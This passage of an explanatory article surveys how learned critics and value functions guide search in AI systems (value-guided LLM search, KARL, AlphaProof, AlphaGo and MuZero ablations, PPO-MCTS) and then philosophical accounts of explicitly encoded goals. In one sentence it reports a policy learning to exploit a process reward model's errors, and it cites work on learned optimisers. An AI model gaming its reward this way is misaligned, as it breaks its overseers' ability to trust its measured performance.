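| Vote weighted by the value model | 43.2% |
| Search guided by the value model, then a weighted vote | 45.7% |
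| Same search, guided by Math-Shepherd | 41.6% |
| Same search, guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 40.2% |

Most of the gain over a single attempt comes from voting, which needs no value model. The value model adds another six points, partly by weighting the vote and partly by guiding the search. Its effect on the search was isolated by picking blocks at random while still using the value model to weight the final vote. This was less accurate at every budget than picking the highest-valued block.

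Guided answers were also shorter, averaging 11,219 tokens against 12,793. This may be because the training labels mark an answer as a failure if it is cut off by the length limit.

The other two scorers in the table were more than four times as large as the value model but barely improved on majority voting. Wang and colleagues suspect that the very long reasoning of the DeepSeek models was too unlike the scorers' training data. For the same reason, their value model helped less as the policy grew. It beat majority voting by 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter policy, but by only 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter policy.

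Scorers also transfer poorly between kinds of task. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on agents that use software tools. Each of the 984 test cases gives the history so far, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one, and the scorer has to pick the correct action. Guessing would get 50%. Many of the general PRMs, trained on mathematics or web browsing, scored little or no higher than 55%, while PRMs trained on tool use did much better.

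### KARL, an agent with a small critic

*KARL* (2026) applies value-guided search to an agent of the same name, which Databricks trained to answer questions by searching large collections of documents. At every turn, the agent writes two candidates for its next step, each of which might be a new search query, a summary of the work so far or a final answer. A value model with 4 billion parameters scores both, and the agent continues with the higher-scoring one and never returns to the other. The system runs many of these searches in parallel and chooses among their final answers by vote.

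After training the agent, Databricks trained the value model on the agent's own attempts. It labeled each attempt right or wrong and applied that label to every token the agent had written, excluding the text of retrieved documents. The score therefore estimates the agent's chance of reaching a correct answer from a given point. The agent itself was trained without a learned value model, using the rewards of a group of attempts as the baseline, somewhat as GRPO does.

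The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, where each question gives several clues and only one person, place or thing fits them all. With value-guided search and weighted voting, the agent scored 70.4% on 230 questions. The same agent scored 57% in a separate experiment without value-guided search. Choosing the final answer by best-of-n again worked less well than voting. As the number of parallel searches grew, the agent also found more of the documents it needed, although nobody had trained the value model to predict that. Finding the right documents presumably makes success more likely, so a model that predicts success well would give higher scores to searches that find them.

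### A scorer that allows for repairs

A PRM that learns to spot the first error has trouble with models that correct themselves. Gan and colleagues designed theirs around that problem. It gives each step two probabilities, a break probability b that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning and a repair probability r that it fixes an earlier error. If g is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, then afterwards it is

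g × (1 − b) + (1 − g) × r

Suppose the score g is 0.95 when the model writes "17 × 4 = 58", and the scorer sets the break probability b at 0.9 and the repair probability r at 0. The score drops to 0.095. If the model then writes "wait, that should be 68", with b at 0.05 and r at 0.8, the score recovers to 0.81. The score estimates whether the reasoning so far is valid, meaning free of unresolved errors. Because each score depends on the ones before it, the researchers could train the scorer on both human step labels and final outcomes. The outcome labels adjusted the break and repair probabilities of earlier steps.

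The test used beam search, keeping four partial solutions at a time and extending each in 4, 8 or 12 ways. The policy model had 1.7 billion parameters, and all the scorers in this table had 4 billion. The figures are accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Labels used to train the scorer | 4 extensions | 8 extensions | 12 extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
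| Final outcomes only | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Both, with break and repair | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

In a separate test, the same policy got 65.8% with one unguided attempt, so searching with the scorer trained only on step labels seems to have been worse than not searching. One plausible reason is that a step can be valid without making progress, such as by restating the question. The amount of data probably matters too. A larger PRM with far more step-level training data reached 74% to 76% in the same search.

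The break-and-repair scorer beat the scorer trained on outcomes, which is a value function in the strict sense. Evidently, a score can be a good guide for search without being a prediction of success. Gan and colleagues removed one kind of label at a time from their own method and found that outcome labels mattered more for search, but that both kinds were needed to find errors in a written solution.

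### AlphaProof, where a checker decides when to stop

AlphaProof's critic, as the previous section explained, estimates the work left in a proof. Its value V is minus the number of tactics still to come in the longest branch. Hubert and colleagues convert it into a score for the search with

Q = γ^(−V − 1)

If γ is 0.9, for example, a proof that needs one more tactic scores 1, one that needs three scores 0.81, and one that needs ten scores 0.39. When a tactic splits the problem into parts, the search uses 1 − Q instead and favours the part that looks hardest.

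AlphaProof discards its failed attempts before training, so its critic learns only from finished proofs and disproofs. In the main stage of training, 90% of these examples come from the system's own work and 10% from human-written proofs. The critic estimates how long a proof will be if the system finds one, so it can signal a low chance of success only by predicting a long proof.

AlphaProof's search ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, or when the computing budget runs out, regardless of the critic's scores. AlphaProof then runs standard Lean on the whole file as an independent check, and confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms. A system like KARL has no such checker when a user asks a new question, so a wrong answer that the value model scores highly can reach the user.

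For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also keeps training after it receives the problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, and the network learns from its attempts at them, so both the policy and the critic change before the problem is solved. On past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips. With the extra training it solved 58.3%, but that took the equivalent of 500 days on one chip for each problem.

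Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, introduced AlphaProof Nexus, a larger system that calls AlphaProof as a tool. As *OEIS Open* (2026) describes it, agents running on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro write and revise proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps still to fill. Other agents, running on the smaller Gemini 3.0 Flash, rank the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system converts the rankings into Elo ratings, as in chess, and uses them to decide which sketches to develop further. A high rating means only that the ranking agents preferred a sketch to others. Here too, the search ends only when a sketch has no gaps left and passes validation.

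### Models that score their own work

The generator and the critic often share weights. In AlphaProof's network, one encoder reads the state of the proof and feeds both a policy that writes tactics and a smaller part that outputs the value. In *Aristotle*, a single language model does both jobs, and a token in the prompt selects which one. To replace the critic in these designs without affecting the generator, engineers would have to give the critic its own network. But both designs still produce a value that someone could read or overwrite without changing the policy's output, which is the test for a runtime critic.

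This test is much harder to apply to another of KARL's modes, called parallel thinking. The agent answers the question several times, and then the same model reads all the answers and writes a final one. It can run new searches at this stage and isn't limited to the answers it has read. On one benchmark of questions about internal company notes, the final answer was better than all five attempts 23.7% of the time. The model must be evaluating the answers in some sense, but it doesn't output a score for any of them.

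When a reasoning model writes "wait, that should be 68" in the middle of a solution, any critic it has is also inside the policy. Using the same weights to generate and check an answer can cause the model to miss its own errors. If it calculates 17 × 4 as 58, it may well accept 58 when it checks. Pan and colleagues list self-preference bias, where a model favours its own output, among the known weaknesses of feedback from AI judges.

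### What leading systems use

The most detailed public descriptions are of systems that developers build around a language model. Aarhus University, where one of the Nexus paper's authors works, reports that the strongest systems for research mathematics are typically agentic harnesses built on models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, runs it repeatedly and determines how the results are used. Some harnesses include a separate critic, such as the raters in Nexus. The agent that *OEIS Open* tested is a plain loop without one, in which a model uses tools to work on a proof until it succeeds or runs out of time or money.

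Neither account covers how GPT Pro and Gemini Pro produce an answer, so we don't know from them whether those models use a critic of their own. It is hard to tell from outside, because an answer that a verifier picked from eight candidates looks like any other, and a long, careful solution could come from a search or from a policy that has learned to check itself. Wei, Pu and colleagues described a move away from critics in training, but developers can still add a critic later, as Databricks did.

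The same model can run with a critic on one task and without one on another. Databricks built KARL's value-guided agent as a drop-in replacement for the ordinary one, and used value-guided search on BrowseComp-Plus, where short factual answers make voting easy. It used parallel thinking on all its benchmarks.

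## How much of the behaviour depends on the critic being there?

Researchers can measure what a runtime critic contributes by letting a trained system's policy act alone and comparing its results with those of the full system. The effect varies widely. In Go, a program without its search would almost never beat the same program with it, while in some Atari games the two score about the same.

### Go programs without their search

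Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without search, so that it played the move its policy rated most probable. This raw network reached an Elo rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program with five seconds of search per move. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

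Using its policy alone, the raw network still played almost as well as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui two years earlier, in 2015. That version rated 3,144 in the same tournament, and it used a policy, a value network and a search spread over 176 graphics processors.

More search improves play in Go even after training has finished. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of AlphaZero from Facebook, reports that doubling the search adds about 200 Elo points to the final model. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, and it played Go better still when they allowed it up to 10 seconds.

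### What disappears along with the search

Turning off the search removes both the critic and lookahead. When AlphaZero's search finds a forced checkmate, it gets the result from the rules rather than from the critic, and the raw network loses this ability to search ahead too. The gap of 2,130 points therefore measures the combined effect of losing both.

The search and the critic are also hard to separate in principle. Suppose AlphaZero's network returned a value of zero for every position, but the search still ran. In an opening position, where no simulation reaches the end of the game, every move's Q would stay at zero and the exploration bonus alone would direct the search. The search would visit moves in proportion to their prior probabilities and then play the move with the highest prior, just as the raw network does. Looking ahead there doesn't improve the choice of move unless the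 search can evaluate the positions it reaches. The critic is also more useful when the search can apply it to positions several moves away.

DeepMind came closer to isolating the critic with the original AlphaGo, which could also judge positions using quick playouts. Its developers removed one part at a time and measured how well the program played without it.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo |
|---|---|
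| Complete program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without the quick playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Search with the value network, without the policy network or playouts | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |

Removing the value network lowered playing strength by 474 points. The search and the policy prior were unchanged, so the drop is a fairly direct measure of the learned critic's contribution, though the playouts could partly make up for its absence. Removing the policy network lowered playing strength by 813 points, even though a simpler policy supplied the priors. The prior therefore had a large influence on the choice of move, because it directed the search toward some moves over others.

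The versions of AlphaGo without playouts are closer to AlphaGo Zero, which doesn't use them. In these versions, neither the policy network nor the value network with search accounts for most of the strength on its own. Adding the value network and search to the policy network raised the rating by 660 points, from 1,517 to 2,177, and adding the policy network to a search that already had the value network raised it by 522.

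### MuZero on eight tasks

MuZero depends much less on its search in Atari than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran the trained program on 57 Atari games with different numbers of simulations. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which leaves the choice to the policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that searching longer helps less in Atari because the learned model is less accurate there.

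A trained MuZero might do well without search because the task is easy, or because search had already improved its policy during training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these possibilities in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. MuZero uses search to produce the visit shares that train its policy, to choose actions while it gathers experience, and to choose actions after training. The researchers turned these uses on and off across eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, a small maze game called Minipacman, and simulations of swinging a double pendulum upright (Acrobot), making a cheetah run and making a humanoid stand.

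In the table, 0 is an untrained agent's score and 100 is full MuZero's. Every agent shown chose its actions at test time from the policy alone. The tasks that gain most from search at test time come first.

| Task | Deep search only to train the policy | Deep search only to gather experience | Deep search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
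| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

Agents in the last column had the same training as full MuZero, so the gap between their scores and 100 is what search adds at test time. The median gap is about 10 points. Search during training matters far more. An agent that looked only one step ahead to train its policy, and never searched to choose an action, had a median score of 46.7.

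Acrobot and Go are the clear exceptions. Without search at test time, the Acrobot score fell from 620 to 203, and wins against Pachi, a Go program of strong amateur level, fell from 72% to 40%. Hamrick and colleagues count only these two as strongly helped by search at test time. The scale arguably understates the effect in Sokoban, where the share of puzzles solved fell from 97% to 85%, a drop of 12 points in the table but a fivefold increase in failures.

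Searching longer than in training did not help overall. With 625 simulations per action instead of the usual 10 to 50, agents on seven of the tasks scored a median of 4.7 points below their normal level. Replacing MuZero's learned model with an exact simulator typically raised scores by only about 2 points.

In another experiment, they kept the critic but removed the policy prior, replacing MuZero's usual search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the policy and then takes the one with the highest value. Scores collapsed even when an exact simulator supplied the consequences of each action, so that only the critic could be wrong. In Sokoban, an agent that used five simulations to try each of the five possible actions once, then took the highest-valued one, performed much worse than an agent that followed its policy.

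Hamrick and colleagues think the critic makes larger errors after actions the policy would rarely take, because it was trained on few of the situations that follow. Jinke He and colleagues found the same weakness in MuZero's model. MuZero's critic therefore gives useful guidance only while the policy prior keeps the search to situations like those in training.

### A language model that keeps its PPO critic

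Liu and colleagues tested PPO-MCTS, a token-by-token search that uses the critic kept from PPO training, on four tasks. Both sides of each comparison used the same trained policy.

| Task and measure | Policy alone | With the critic and search |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: positive continuations of negative prompts | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Sentiment: negative continuations of positive prompts | 65.3% | 91.1% |
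| Toxicity: average of the worst score in 25 samples | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Knowledge: another model's accuracy when given a generated fact | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Chatbot: average score from a reward model | 1.718 | 1.753 |

The gains are large for sentiment and toxicity and small for the other two tasks. In the knowledge task, the second model answered 55.1% of commonsense questions correctly without help. The generated facts raised that score by 3.6 points without search and by 4.0 points with it. In the chatbot task, human judges preferred the answers found by search by a margin of 5 percentage points.

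Human judges also confirmed the change in sentiment, the quality that training had rewarded. When the aim was a positive text, they found the search's version more positive in 49% of comparisons and the policy's in 27%. But they more often thought the policy's text fitted the prompt better, by 44% to 37% for positive texts and by 50% to 30% for negative ones.

Liu and colleagues then varied the method on the positive-sentiment task. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

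| Method | Positive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-n, chosen by the critic | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-n, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Critic scores each possible next token, no tree | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward model as critic | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Policy alone, after 5 times as much training | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| Policy alone, after 10 times as much training | 86.3% | 4.12 |
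| Tree search with the critic (PPO-MCTS) | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| PPO-MCTS, after 5 times as much training | 96.2% | 3.72 |

The critic was the best guide for writing a text but no use for choosing among 50 finished ones. PPO trains it to predict the return from unfinished text, so its output on a finished text need not match the reward. A critic that is present at runtime can therefore contribute nothing if the system consults it at the wrong point.

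Replacing the critic with the reward model leaves the policy and the tree search unchanged, so the fall from 86.7% to 81.0% comes from the evaluator alone. In the chatbot task, the same swap reduced the average score to 1.700, slightly below the policy's score without search, even though the reward model guiding the search also graded the results. The reward model had learned to grade complete answers and apparently gave poor guidance on partial ones.

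These experiments compare the critic with another evaluator, not with an uninformative one. The closest to an uninformative evaluator is a run with one simulation per token and only one candidate token, so the critic could not affect the choice. The output was positive 64% of the time and had almost no variety. Some of the improvement over the policy alone may therefore come from choosing words less randomly, which doesn't require a critic.

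Longer training eventually matched the search on sentiment, but the text became less fluent. Combining the two did better than either alone. By Liu and colleagues' simplest estimate, though, searching with 50 simulations per token makes generating text 100 times slower, not counting the time saved by reusing parts of the tree.

### A robot arm that searches with its critic

Yang and colleagues trained their simulated robot arm with Soft Actor-Critic, an actor-critic method suited to continuous movements. Their search, PACHS, always explores the possible movement with the lowest total of

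cost so far + w × critic's estimate of the remaining cost

where w sets how strongly the critic influences the order. The search can go back to an earlier movement if a promising path fails.

In the main task, the arm had to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The policy alone succeeded in 93% of cases when the target was fixed and in 20% when it was random. PACHS found a solution every time in both. PACHS also did much better than the policy alone when the table had obstacles that neither network had been trained with.

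Some of this improvement comes from having a simulator and many attempts, so Yang and colleagues also ran the policy repeatedly in parallel, with the same limit of 100,000 simulated movements. On the obstacle task, the repeated runs solved many cases early and then stopped improving, while PACHS kept solving more. Extra attempts therefore don't explain all of the improvement. But PACHS adds both the critic and the ability to branch and go back, so this comparison can't show how much the critic contributes on its own.

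Beam search, which used the same policy and critic, did worst of all the methods on the pushing tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that not every search strategy helps. One plausible reason is that beam search could not go back when the critic scored a movement incorrectly.

In another task, the arm had to reach into a shelf without a collision. PACHS succeeded on all 100 targets, but so did an older search that used a hand-designed distance to the target instead of a learned critic. A learned critic matters most when it is hard to write down a good estimate of the remaining work, as with pushing an object around.

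PACHS kept its advantage when the arm had to alternate between planning and moving. Each method had three seconds to plan, the arm made ten movements in a separate simulator, and the method then planned again from the new situation. PACHS succeeded more often than the policy alone or the repeated attempts on all three pushing tasks.

### DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts

The main evidence against critics in language models is DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1, which lists process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search among the approaches that failed. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to label steps reliably, and a policy trained against a process reward model learned to exploit the reward model's errors. With tree search, there were far too many possible continuations of a text to explore, and the developers found it difficult to train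 a value model good enough to guide the search.

Most of these objections concern training. DeepSeek acknowledges in the same report that a process reward model can help rank finished answers or guide a search, and that tree search can improve answers when a good value model already exists. But it could not use search to keep improving the policy, as AlphaZero does.

Wang and colleagues' value-guided search later avoided two of the obstacles, since it needed neither defined steps nor step labels. As the previous section described, they found that picking blocks with the critic worked better than picking them at random. Their comparison is one of the few direct tests of a runtime critic in a language model.

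Wang and colleagues did not train the policy on what the search found, so their results do not resolve DeepSeek's central difficulty. AlphaProof does train its policy on the results of its own search, but it works in formal mathematics, where Lean can check every proof.

### When the policy has absorbed the search

Amortisation means doing a large computation during training so that a smaller one can reproduce its results later. AlphaZero and MuZero amortise their search by training the policy to match the share of visits the search gives each move. In the earlier example, successful training would raise the policy's probability for move A from 20% to about 91%. The policy would then choose A without any search, although it learned to do so because of the critic's evaluations.

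This explains why Hamrick and colleagues found that search was very important in training but often unimportant afterwards. Schrittwieser and colleagues offer the same explanation for Atari, where they think the policy has internalised the benefits of search by the end of training.

Amortisation is often incomplete. Each time the policy improves, the search starts from a better prior and can improve on it again. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' tests, search outperformed the policy alone throughout training, by a small margin in Ms. Pacman and a large one in Go. *ELF OpenGo* attributes the continuing benefit of search in its final model to the network's limited capacity. Go may have too many positions that need separate calculation for one pass through a network to handle.

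Where amortisation works, an agent that consults a value function when it acts can behave like one that doesn't. MuZero's median score in the game Hero was 29,917 with search and 29,970 without it. Such similar scores don't prove that the agents take the same actions in every situation, but we can't tell from the scores which agent uses a critic.

Similar behaviour can also come from different designs. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) compares two controllers that refine an internal calculation up to eight times before each action. An earlier method, POGP, predicts the value after each refinement and stops when further gains look small. The paper's own method, AIC, also learns to predict values, but a separate output decides when to stop.

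| Simulated body | POGP, return | AIC, return | POGP, refinements per action | AIC, refinements per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 330 | 325 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d | 180 | 183 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Ant | 91 | 88 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Hopper | 205 | 208 | 5.9 | 4.5 |

The returns differ by less than the variation between training runs. Yet changing POGP's predicted values could change when it stops and therefore what it does. Salla and Stepputtis show that replacing AIC's predictions after training, by contrast, does not change its behaviour at all. Learning to predict values still mattered during AIC's training, because it shaped the internal features the policy uses. On one task, built around rare events, it accounted for most of AIC's improvement over a controller that always made the same number of refinements.

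Reversing the critic's values after training would also distinguish the two MuZero agents in Hero. The agent without search would play exactly as before, while the agent with search could start choosing different actions.

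## What would count as an explicitly encoded goal?

If reversing a critic's values changes a system's choices, the critic influences the system, but influence alone doesn't make something a goal. A heating system's behaviour depends on its thermometer's reading, but that reading isn't the system's goal. Engineers, biologists and philosophers disagree about what else a goal needs. Some require something inside the system that describes the goal or measures the distance to it. Others appeal to the system's history or to how it maintains itself.

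### Feedback and reference signals

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, started from machines that correct their own course. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the system reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because its hands aren't moving towards any final position.

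The torpedo steers by negative feedback, using signals from the target to measure how far off course it is and reduce that error. This answers an old objection that explaining behaviour by its purpose requires a future event to cause a present one. The torpedo responds to its current error, whether or not it ever hits the target.

Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately left internal structure out of their method. Their account requires an error signal but no stored description of the goal, which is a problem when the goal is missing. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon heading for a home stream that has dried up. The salmon still seems to have a goal, even though the stream can no longer produce a signal.

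If behaviour is all that matters, very simple objects also seem to count as goal-directed. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it up the side. In *Teleology*, Tugby describes how some philosophers excluded such cases by adding requirements about internal parts that an ordinary ball doesn't meet. He points out that they could instead have accepted the ball as goal-directed to a very low degree.

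Powers, in a 1973 paper reprinted in *Living Control Systems* (1989), put the goal inside the system. His model has a sensor signal, which reports some quantity, and a reference signal, which specifies what the report should be. The system compares the two,

error = reference signal − sensor signal

and acts to keep the error near zero. To find out what a system controls, an experimenter disturbs some quantity and sees whether the system resists. Powers imagines a soldier at attention with one arm hanging straight down. If the arm were limp, a sideways force of 1 kilogram would raise it by about 30 degrees. If it moves only 1 degree, the soldier is controlling its position. Now someone orders the soldier to point at a passing helicopter. The arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it follows the helicopter. A higher control system is keeping the arm on target, and it does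 so by changing the lower system's reference signal.

This explains how different movements can produce the same result. A rat trained to press a lever moves right if it starts to the left of the lever, and left if it starts to the right. But the test identifies only the controlled quantity. It can't locate the reference signal or show that the system has a separate one, since Powers accepts that other arrangements of parts would be equivalent. He also leaves open where the reference signal comes from.

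### Programs and representations

In *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), the biologist Ernst Mayr argued that behaviour is goal-directed when a program guides it. He thought that feedback makes goal-seeking more precise but isn't the essence of it. A program contains a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint. It physically exists before the behaviour starts, so the goal is in the program, not in the future. A falling stone has an end point but no program, so reaching the ground isn't its goal. Some programs leave gaps for experience to fill. A gosling inherits the tendency to follow a parent, but it has to learn which animal to follow.

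Okasha objects that the genome is not a fixed set of instructions. Which genes are active often depends on the surroundings, so calling the genome a program is at best a metaphor. Software is literally a program, but applying the criterion to it covers too much, because everything a computer does comes from a program, including displaying the time. The blueprint is the more useful part of Mayr's definition of a program, since software can contain instructions without any description of where they lead. Mayr came to regard machines as only analogous to goal-directed organisms, although he also held that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition.

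Another approach requires a representation of the goal. Woodfield (1976) treated wanting something as the core case and, as Okasha explains, extended the idea to any process produced by an inner state enough like wanting. Ernest Nagel replied that a tadpole develops into a frog without any inner state that resembles a desire. *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action* (Adams and Mele 1989) combines representation with feedback. It draws on Adams's earlier control model, in which a system represents its goal state, receives information about its present state, and acts to reduce the difference.

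The main reason to require a representation is that it can exist even when the thing aimed at doesn't, as with the salmon. The requirement also allows that people who try something once and give up had a goal, although they showed none of the torpedo's persistence. Okasha thinks requiring a representation is the most promising way to defend the view that goals are real features of the world and not something people read into it. The representation need not be conscious, but it must help to produce the behaviour.

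It can be hard to tell whether a system has an explicitly encoded goal. *Portia* spiders reach their prey by detours during which they lose sight of it, and they appear to survey the ground before setting off. Okasha reports experiments showing that they choose their direction at each moment by a rule of thumb based on the horizontal lines they can see, rather than planning the route.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. A route planner that compares journeys by travel time fits this definition, but a game-playing policy that maps a position directly to a move doesn't, however well it plays, unless it searches internally.

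The AI researcher Richard Ngo considers this definition a promising start but finds "explicit representation" tricky, because it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition might therefore exclude humans, which would be awkward. Ngo also objects that the definition doesn't distinguish planners such as people from gradient descent, the training procedure that improves a network through many small adjustments.

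### Purposes from history or self-maintenance

Selected-effects theories define a part's function as the effect for which past selection favoured it, and they don't require any inner description of a goal. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals survive. *Teleological Functionalism* explains that this appeals to philosophers of mind because they need to account for mistakes. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping. Similarly, a mental state can be about the thing that should cause it, even when something else caused it.

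A selected effect can differ from a goal. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water as the light changes. Experiments with lamps can show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. But selection probably favoured the behaviour for a benefit correlated with light level, such as avoiding predators. In a tank without predators, the plankton would presumably still respond to the lamp. Their evolutionary history explains why they respond to light, but it doesn't by itself identify what they are tracking now. Butlin's account also relies on history, but on the history of the system's own learning.

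*Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, offers an organisational theory, which bases purposes on self-maintenance instead of past selection. On this theory, things can go well or badly for an organism because it has to keep itself going. Its goals are temporary states towards which its perception and action tend, and they belong to a network of means and ends that maintains the organism. The theory is attractive because it makes an organism's purposes depend on how it works now, so even one with no ancestors could have them.

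But people pursue many things that don't help to maintain them. A chess player who wants checkmate won't die without it, so the theory has to connect checkmate to something the player does maintain, such as a set of habits. AlphaZero is a harder case because its moves do nothing to keep the program in existence. On a strict reading of the theory, AlphaZero has no goals of its own.

### Doubts about measuring goals

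Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internal states. Among behavioural methods, they mainly criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores how well a system's choices fit the hypothesis that it is optimising a particular quantity. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that is searching for cheese from one that is wandering.

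Even when there is cheese, the mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, since all three fit the same behaviour. An experimenter can rule some of them out by offering different food, but there will always be finer distinctions left to test.

Looking inside the mouse for its goal brings other problems, because two systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. A goal can also depend partly on the surroundings. For example, a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese at all.

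To support the argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that networks don't encode goals, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights without changing what it computes. A classifier that reads the weights directly can therefore receive very different inputs from similar networks.

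A runtime critic avoids part of this problem. Engineers built it and know which number is its output, so they don't have to search the weights for it. They still have to decide what that number represents, so the yellow cheese problem remains.

### Set points and values

A thermostat set to 20°C in a room at 17°C has an error of 3 degrees. The set point is the target, and the error shows how far the room's temperature is from it and in which direction. When the error reaches zero, the heating can stop.

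A value function ranks states or actions but doesn't specify a state in which the task is complete. The robot's stored values of 0.81 for left and 1.31 for right indicate only which turn is better. Adding 10 to both values would not change its choice, whereas adding 10 to the thermostat's set point would make it heat the room to 30°C.

A ranking can have the same effect as a set point, though. Suppose a thermostat stored a value for every temperature, highest at 20°C and lower on either side, and always moved the room towards a higher value. It would also keep the room at 20°C, but the target would not be written down anywhere, so an engineer would have to find it by searching for the highest value. If the heating could reach only 18°C, the thermostat would rank that as the best available temperature without calculating that the room was 2 degrees too cold.

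Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, propose that in people and other animals the set points come first and value comes from them. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the reward arrives from outside, like points in a video game. But nothing in nature hands an animal a score. The taste of an apple is only a sensation, and the animal has to work out what it is worth. In their framework, which builds on older theories of hunger and thirst, the brain represents the current internal state and a desired one. If δ is the distance between them, the reward for an action is

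R = δ before − δ after

Suppose the set point is 10 for both food and water, and a thirsty animal has 6 units of food and 2 of water. Its straight-line distance from the set point is √(4² + 8²), or about 8.9. Drinking two units of water reduces the distance to 7.2, a reward of 1.7. Eating two units of food reduces it only to 8.2, a reward of 0.7, so the animal drinks. Once its water reaches 10, with food still at 6, the same drink would take it past the set point for water and have a reward of −0.5.

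Juechems and Summerfield apply this to human ambitions too. A student might choose the goal of becoming a lawyer and then do whatever brings it closer, without comparing every possible future. In standard reinforcement learning, they argue, an agent doesn't compute with goals, and goals instead emerge as a by-product of policies that maximise expected reward.

They accept that set points don't explain everything. Hungry animals drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no food value, and people who become rich often want more money. But some evidence suggests that taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even when customers are plentiful.

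If rewards come from a set point, a value function trained on them predicts future progress, while the set point defines what counts as progress. Without discounting, the rewards on the way to the set point add up to the distance covered. The thirsty animal's expected return is therefore 8.9 if it is certain to get there, while an animal already at the set point has an expected return of 0. A value function that had learned these returns perfectly would give the satisfied state the lowest value, because there is nothing left to gain.

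### Five tests

"Explicit representation" is easier to assess as several smaller questions. The accounts above suggest five tests for whether an item is an explicitly encoded goal.

1. Is the item separable? Someone should be able to point to it and alter it without altering the rest of the system. This test comes from Mayr's program and Powers's reference signal. The ball in the bowl fails, because no part of it stands for the bottom.

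2. Does the system read it while choosing? Woodfield and Adams and Mele give the representation of a goal a role in causing behaviour. A company's mission statement fails this test if nobody ever consults it.

3. Is it about outcomes? Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose by a final condition. The spider's rule of thumb fails, because it specifies the next movement and not a place to reach.

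4. Does changing it alone change what the system pursues? In Powers's example, the soldier's arm follows the helicopter because one control system changes another's reference signal. Psychologists use a similar test on animals. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food after an experimenter has made the food unattractive, they regard the pressing as a habit. A weak battery fails the test, because it affects how well a machine works and not what it is working towards.

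5. Does it set the standard of success, so that it can't itself be mistaken about it? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that beliefs are true or false, while desires are satisfied or unsatisfied. If it rains, a belief that today is sunny is false, but a wish for sun is only unsatisfied. Selected-effects and organisational theories also motivate this test, since they try to explain how a system can go wrong. But they find the standard in past selection or self-maintenance, so they allow an inner target to be wrong too.

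### Trying the tests on a thermostat and an instruction

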